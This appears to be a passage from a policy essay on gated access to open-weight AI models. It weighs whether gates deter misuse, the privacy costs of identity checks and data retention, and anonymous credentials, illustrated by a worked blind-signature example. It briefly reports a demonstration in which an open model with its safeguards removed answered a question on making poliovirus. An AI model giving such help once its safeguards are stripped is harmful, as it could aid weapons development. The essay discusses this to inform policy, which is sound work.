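The opposing view is that a barrier can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop everyone. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) opposes a general ban on open models but would outlaw those that fail a safety review. Platforms such as Hugging Face and the large cloud companies would have to obey American law. Determined people might still find the weights, but ordinary companies and users would probably stay away. MacCarthy compares this with laws against guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, which governments enforce even though some people break them.

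The comparison with guns is weak because each additional gun has to be made and moved, while a single leaked file can supply everyone. Copyright is a closer comparison. Pirated films are still available, but removing them from mainstream sites makes them less convenient and riskier to find. MacCarthy goes too far in claiming that people would need a platform like Hugging Face or a cloud company to get or run a dangerous model. The LLaMA torrent needed no such platform, and many models run on private machines. MacCarthy recognises that American law has little reach abroad and looks to cooperation with China to fill that gap.

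Barriers should work best against people with little skill or patience, but only if no one has already removed a model's safeguards for them. MacCarthy describes a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, asked an open model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. The account doesn't establish whether the instructions would have worked. The demonstration suggests that a gate on an original model will deter few beginners if a modified copy is easy to find online.

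Barriers can also give defenders time while open models trail closed ones. According to security researchers cited in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), companies using the best closed models to find and fix flaws may keep an advantage over attackers using open ones. Anthropic had limited access to Mythos for a similar reason. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) reports that the company was worried about what the model could do in cyberattacks, so it released Fable, a limited version, more widely.

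The delay is useful only if defenders have the model and make repairs before attackers catch up. The June order also took Fable away from defenders, so for those weeks it held back some of the people a delay is meant to help.

Some models should probably not be fully open, at least at first. If a model gives substantial new help with a biological weapon and nothing comparable is available, even a few months' delay could matter a great deal, and the inconvenience to researchers is minor by comparison. Hosted access would protect such a model better than a gated download.

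### When each argument holds

The most important condition is whether people can get an equally capable model without a gate. The models must be compared on the dangerous ability in question, not on general benchmarks.

| Condition | A selective gate is easier to justify if | It is harder to justify if |
|---|---|---|
| Ungated alternatives | None has the same dangerous ability | One is already available |
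| Copies | The licence forbids sharing and few people have the weights | Anyone may redistribute the model |
| Likely misusers | They lack the skill or patience to look elsewhere | They are well funded and determined |
| Rejected users | They can use a hosted version and appeal | They get no reason and no alternative |
| Time gained | Defenders use it to make repairs | Nobody has a plan for it |

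Leaks and mistaken rejections weaken the case further as the number of applicants grows. A specialist biological model with a few hundred users could meet most of the conditions in the middle column, while a popular general-purpose model that anyone may redistribute meets few.

SAM 3 also seems a poor candidate for gating. Its licence appears to allow redistribution, and a converted copy is already on another page, so the gate can do little to contain the model. Meta may have legal reasons for screening people, and the gate lets it record who accepted its terms. But when Meta refuses a student without explanation, the student loses a research project, and someone with worse intentions can still use the copy.

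Conditions change, so a gate that made sense at release may not make sense a year later. Developers could say in advance what would lead them to remove it, such as an outside evaluator finding that an ungated model has the same dangerous abilities. Researchers would then know what they were waiting for, and developers would have to keep checking whether the gate still prevented anything.

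## What identity checks and tracking cost in privacy

Gates and identity checks also produce personal data that somebody has to store and protect. When a person downloads an ungated model from Hugging Face without logging in, the platform collects little more than a network address and some device details. A gate adds contact details and sometimes the person's employer or intended use. Vetting can add a passport and a photograph of the applicant's face, and an incident report may contain somebody's private conversation with a model.

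### Who holds the data, and for how long

Most of what outsiders know about how identity checks and tracking affect privacy comes from the companies' own policies. ConductAtlas, a service that archives such policies, has saved copies of Hugging Face's several times in 2026.

| Data | Who holds it | Who else may see it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on a gate's form | Hugging Face and the model's author | Anyone the author shares them with | No limit in Hugging Face's guide to gates |
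| Network address, location, device | Hugging Face | Companies in the same group, or a future buyer | No stated period |
| Identity document and selfie, for Anthropic | Persona | Anthropic, and authorities with a valid legal demand | Anthropic decides |
| Prompts, outputs and harm in an incident report | Everyone who receives the report | The public, if a database publishes it | Each recipient decides |

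The personal data collected by an access gate spread most easily. When an organisation reviews requests by hand, Hugging Face by default emails the organisation's first five administrators about new requests, and the model's author can download the whole list of applicants as a file. After that, the platform has little control over the list. Any account can publish a gated model, so the names may go to a large company with privacy lawyers or to a stranger with no privacy policy.

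Meta's *Request Access to Llama Models* form requires applicants to give their legal name, date of birth, email address, country, organisation and job title. In a test version of a Meta form that yx1203 posted on Hugging Face, Meta's general privacy policy covers the answers, and applicants cannot edit them after submission. European law gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, so Meta would need to offer another way to correct the answers.

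Hugging Face also records the date and location of each session, the visitor's IP address, and the type of device, operating system and browser, according to a clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Automatic Collection of Session, IP, and Device Data*. ConductAtlas found no retention period for any of these. When Hugging Face passes requests to models that other companies host, it does not store prompts or answers, but it keeps debugging logs for up to 30 days, according to its *Security & Compliance*. The company running the model also receives the prompt and has its own policy.

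Meta and Google DeepMind release weights without asking users for a passport, so hosted access is the best guide to what stricter vetting would involve. Anthropic sets the rules for its applicants' identity data, while its contractor, Persona, holds the images. Anthropic can view the images when needed, such as during an appeal, but does not copy them. It promises not to train models on the data or share it for marketing.

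It is harder to find out how long the images are kept. Persona says that retention periods vary, and that a business may need it to keep an ID and selfie as a record or to meet a legal requirement. Anthropic's guide to identity checks says that Anthropic decides how long they are kept, but gives no period and refers applicants to its privacy policy. In the OpenAI forum thread *We need to talk about org verification*, a user quoted terms under which Persona destroys face-scan data once the check is complete or within three years of the person's last contact with Persona, unless the law requires otherwise. The user assumed that Persona keeps the ID itself indefinitely, but the quoted terms do not establish this. People can ask for deletion, but Persona first verifies their identity and may then pass the request to the business that ordered the check.

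Some rules make it impossible to delete all the data from identity checks. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, one person can verify only one account or organisation. To enforce that limit, OpenAI or a contractor has to keep some record of each person who has already passed.

Incident reports may contain the most sensitive details, often about people who never used the model. If a hospital reports that a model changed micrograms to milligrams, the original prompt may include a patient's name, illness and medicines. The supplier, a regulator and the developer of the original model could each end up with a copy. FLARE-AI, the shared reporting form, keeps no copy by default, but that does not limit what the recipients do with theirs. The safest course is for the hospital to reproduce the error with an invented patient and send only that. This works for a simple mistake with units,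 but it may fail if the error depends on an unusual combination of facts in the real record. The hospital then has to decide how much of the record the developer needs.

### Why this matters more for open models

Hosted services usually hold far more information about their users, including everything they type. But many people choose open models to avoid that. In Lee and colleagues' study of the r/LocalLLaMA forum, one member who used models in therapy ran them locally because they had to protect patients' privacy. Another did not want to send code or personal data to "some American company that's getting rich off my data".

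A gate links the therapist's name to a particular model on a particular date, but does not reveal anything the therapist's patients say. An outsider would learn almost nothing from that link if the model is general-purpose, but the link could be revealing if the model specialises in HIV treatment, sexual role-play or the biology of dangerous viruses.

Collecting users' data also does less for safety when a model is downloaded, because the developer cannot stop misuse by closing an account. A verified identity is then useful mainly for tracing a leak or warning the user about a flaw. A passport check may therefore be proportionate for a hosted cyber model but harder to justify for downloadable weights with similar risks, unless the developer has a realistic plan for using the names.

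### What European law expects of a gate

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers organisations outside Europe if they offer goods or services, even free ones, to people there. An organisation may use only the personal data it needs for its purpose (data minimisation). It must be clear about that purpose when it collects the data, and may not later use them in a way that is incompatible with it (purpose limitation). It must delete or anonymise the data when it no longer needs them.

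Meta's Llama form shows how these principles might apply. If Meta wants a date of birth only to keep out children, a yes-or-no question about age would be enough. The full date is easier to justify if Meta uses it to check applicants against sanctions lists, since many people share a name. Asking for a job title looks harder to defend, because the licence lets people in almost any job use the model.

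A developer that collected email addresses to record who accepted its terms could probably also use them to warn people about a dangerous flaw. It would have more trouble justifying using them to advertise a paid product. Hugging Face's privacy policy treats anyone who uses its services as having consented to the policy. The GDPR requires consent to be specific and informed, so this is a weak legal basis for processing personal data. The company may have other bases, such as needing an email address to run an account.

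The most difficult part is deciding when to delete the records. A leaked copy may appear three years after the download, and the developer can trace it only if it still has the record. But the longer the developer keeps the records, the more time thieves have to steal them. The developer could reduce the problem by, for instance, deleting an applicant's stated purpose and job title soon after deciding on the application, while keeping the name and copy number for as long as tracing is realistic.

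### Stolen and compelled records

A single theft from a company that checks identity documents can expose millions of people. On 1 September 2026, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that a criminal service called Nexus was selling scans of driving licences taken from one such company, IDScan.net. In *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms*, Krebs (2026) reports that more than 153 million licences were exposed, from people in the United States and Canada. The licence of the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was among them.

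IDScan learned of the breach on or around the day Krebs published the story. Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*, reports that the company posted a notice three days later, with an instruction that kept search engines from listing it. The notice did not include the number of people affected.

On 23 November, members of Congress from both parties wrote to IDScan and four other identity companies, including Persona, to ask how they secure, share and retain data. The theft was not from Persona, and IDScan is not known to check users of AI models. The case still matters to anyone designing an access gate, because Persona also holds identity documents for many businesses, and people can't change their face or date of birth after a theft as they could a password.

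Attackers also target model platforms. In the July 2026 intrusion, they accessed some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and service credentials, and the company was still checking for effects on customers when it disclosed the attack. Hugging Face states in its privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, that it "cannot guarantee" absolute security.

Authorities can also demand the records. Anthropic discloses identity data in response to valid legal demands, and Hugging Face reserves the right to access some information without consent to meet its legal obligations. A court might demand the name of one person suspected of leaking a model. A less careful government might demand the names of everyone in a city who downloaded a model that answers questions about its leaders. The developer may be able to challenge such a demand, but not having the list is safer.

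Governments can also create pressure to collect more personal data. After the June export order that led Anthropic to turn off two models, a company that wants to avoid a similar shutdown has a strong reason to ask users for proof of nationality in advance.

### Research and writing without a name

Some people have good reasons not to want their name on such a list. A scientist may be testing whether a model gives dangerous advice about viruses. A journalist may be examining a model made by a company that advertises in their newspaper, and a student in an authoritarian country may want to know whether a model repeats official propaganda. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personhood credentials* that people must both be anonymous and believe they are before they will express views that could bring retribution. Even a developer's sincere promise to protect the names may therefore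 not be enough. Nobody can count the researchers who stay away, because people who never apply leave no record.

In discussing watermarks and fingerprints, Longpre and colleagues left open whether people have a right to produce content without attribution. The answer should depend on whether the mark identifies the user. A watermark that is the same in every copy of a model does not. But if each user's copy produced a different watermark and the developer kept a list of recipients, an unsigned pamphlet could be traced to a person.

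The case for anonymity is strongest against the second kind of mark. Dissidents and whistleblowers have long relied on unsigned writing, and in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. That decision restrains governments, so it would not stop a private developer from marking its model. But somebody whose face appears in a fake sexual image has a strong interest in finding out who made it. This could justify tracing a particular image with a court's permission, but it is a poor reason to put a personal mark on everything everyone writes.

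### Proving eligibility without giving a name

Cryptography can prevent some of this loss of privacy. With an anonymous credential, one organisation, the issuer, checks that somebody is eligible, and that person can then prove it elsewhere without being identified. For example, a university could confirm that an applicant works in its biology department, and whoever controls access to the model could accept the university's signature without learning the applicant's name.

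An ordinary signed certificate would be easy to trace. If the university signed a certificate numbered 5 and the gate later received number 5, the two could compare records to identify the holder. A blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in 1982, avoids this by letting the university sign a number it cannot see.

The example below uses very small numbers. All the arithmetic is modulo 33, which means dividing each result by 33 and keeping only the remainder. The university publishes the modulus, *N* = 33, and a public exponent, 3. It keeps a private exponent, 7, to itself.

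1. The applicant picks the message 5 and a secret blinding number, 2. They multiply 5 by 2³, which gives 40, or 7 modulo 33, and send the 7 to the university.
2. The university checks the applicant's identity and job. It then signs by raising 7 to its private exponent. The result is 823,543, or 28 modulo 33.
3. The applicant divides 28 by the blinding number, 2, and gets 14. This is the university's signature on 5, although the university has never seen either number.
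4. The applicant gives the gate 5 and 14. The gate raises 14 to the public exponent, 3, and gets 2,744, or 5 modulo 33. This matches the message, so the gate accepts the signature.

The method works because the two exponents undo each other. For a message *m*, blinding number *r*, public exponent *e* and private exponent *d*,

(*m* · *r*ᵉ)ᵈ = *m*ᵈ · *r* (mod *N*)

Signing turns 2³ back into 2, which the applicant can divide out. Without the blinding, the university would have calculated 5⁷, which is also 14 modulo 33.

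Suppose the gate and the university later compare their records. The gate has 5 and 14, and the university has 7 and 28. These numbers do not identify the applicant, because other messages could also have become 7. An applicant who chose the message 13 and the blinding number 4 would also have sent the university 7. With many applicants, each number the gate receives could have come from any of them.

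Anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and work out the private exponent, so real keys use a much larger modulus, typically more than 600 digits long today. Real systems also sign a scrambled form of the message, called a hash. Otherwise, a forger could choose any number as a signature and cube it to find a message that fits.

The message would normally be a long random serial number. The gate keeps a list of the serial numbers it has accepted, so nobody can use one twice. The university cannot read what it signs, so it needs a separate key for each kind of permission, such as one for general research models and another for models of dangerous viruses.

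### The wider design of personhood credentials

A blind signature of this kind can be used for only one visit, because reusing its serial number would reveal that the same person had returned. Adler and colleagues describe a reusable credential that proves only that the holder is a real person. The holder uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the service never sees the credential itself.

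An issuer gives each person at most one credential, after a check with some offline element, such as a passport or a visit in person. Each service then sees a different pseudonym for the holder. A service can recognise a returning user and suspend one who breaks its rules, but it cannot link that user to their pseudonym on another service, even if the services and the issuer pool their records. Credentials expire, or holders have to reconfirm them periodically, so stealing or buying one is less useful.

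Adler and colleagues had social media and online fraud in mind, but their design would also solve a problem for model gates. A malicious applicant with several accounts can keep applying until a check fails to catch them. A gate that allowed one application per credential could stop most of this without collecting any names. Each person could still make a handful of attempts, because the proposal deliberately includes several issuers so that no single institution can decide who counts as a person online.

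A credential that proves someone is a person doesn't prove they are a qualified biologist. Adler and colleagues allow for combining it with others, such as proof of where the holder studied, but each addition makes the holder easier to identify. If a gate admits only virologists from one small institute, an "anonymous" user may be one of only three people.

Other data from the download can also identify someone. Personhood credentials do not stop websites from recognising people by their browser, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge, and Hugging Face automatically records IP addresses and devices. A gate would have to delete or avoid these records to offer much anonymity. The credential's issuer still has to check each person at least once, so passport details may just be stored in a different database, although one check could replace many. Around 850 million people have no official identification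 and could be excluded if governments are the main issuers.

Safeguards against buying and lending credentials work less well for model downloads than for social media, because someone who borrows a credential for an hour can download the weights and keep them after the credential expires.

No gate on a major open-weight model appears to use an anonymous credential yet. Hugging Face's standard gate collects contact details, and Meta and Google DeepMind also ask for names. People can stay somewhat anonymous at an automatic gate by using an invented username and a spare email address, but this proves nothing about who they are. Some of the technology for anonymous credentials exists outside AI, including British Columbia's Person Credential, which Adler and colleagues consider especially relevant.

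### When an anonymous user leaks the weights

Anonymous credentials hide the identity of anyone who leaks a model as well as that of honest researchers. Suppose a developer gives a specialist biological model to 200 people, puts a different mark in each copy, and later finds copy 83 on a file-sharing network. If the developer kept a list of recipients' names, it can ask the recipient of copy 83 what happened, and sue if necessary. With anonymous credentials, it knows only the pseudonym that received the copy. It can refuse to give that pseudonym its next model, but the current one is already public.

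Adler and colleagues recognise a similar gap when an AI agent harms somebody. To sue the person behind the agent, the victim must first identify them, and a personhood credential alone does not make that possible.

One answer is to let independent trustees lift a user's anonymity, but only when there is good evidence of a leak. When requesting the model, the user would supply their identity in encrypted form, with proof that it is genuine. Five trustees could each hold part of the key, so that any three could decrypt the name together but none could alone.

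This makes tracing possible again but weakens the promise to the user. A court could order three trustees to cooperate, a government could threaten them, or a hacker might steal enough parts of the key. The scheme would also no longer meet Adler and colleagues' standard that nobody can trace the holder, even if every party works together. The trustees would also need evidence beyond the mark, which shows whose copy leaked but not who leaked it. For example, a burglar may have stolen copy 83 from the researcher who held it.

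The trustees seem worth having for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and a developer might reasonably require users' names from the start. The developer would have a small group of users, a licence that forbids sharing, and a serious reason to find anyone who leaked the model.

Developers of most gated models have less reason to check identity. If the licence lets anyone pass on the weights, there is no leaker to find, and unless trade law requires a check, the developer has little use for a legal name or date of birth. A gate that exists only to record agreement to some terms could require only a click. The developer would lose its list of people to warn about flaws, but it could offer an optional email field and post the same warnings publicly.
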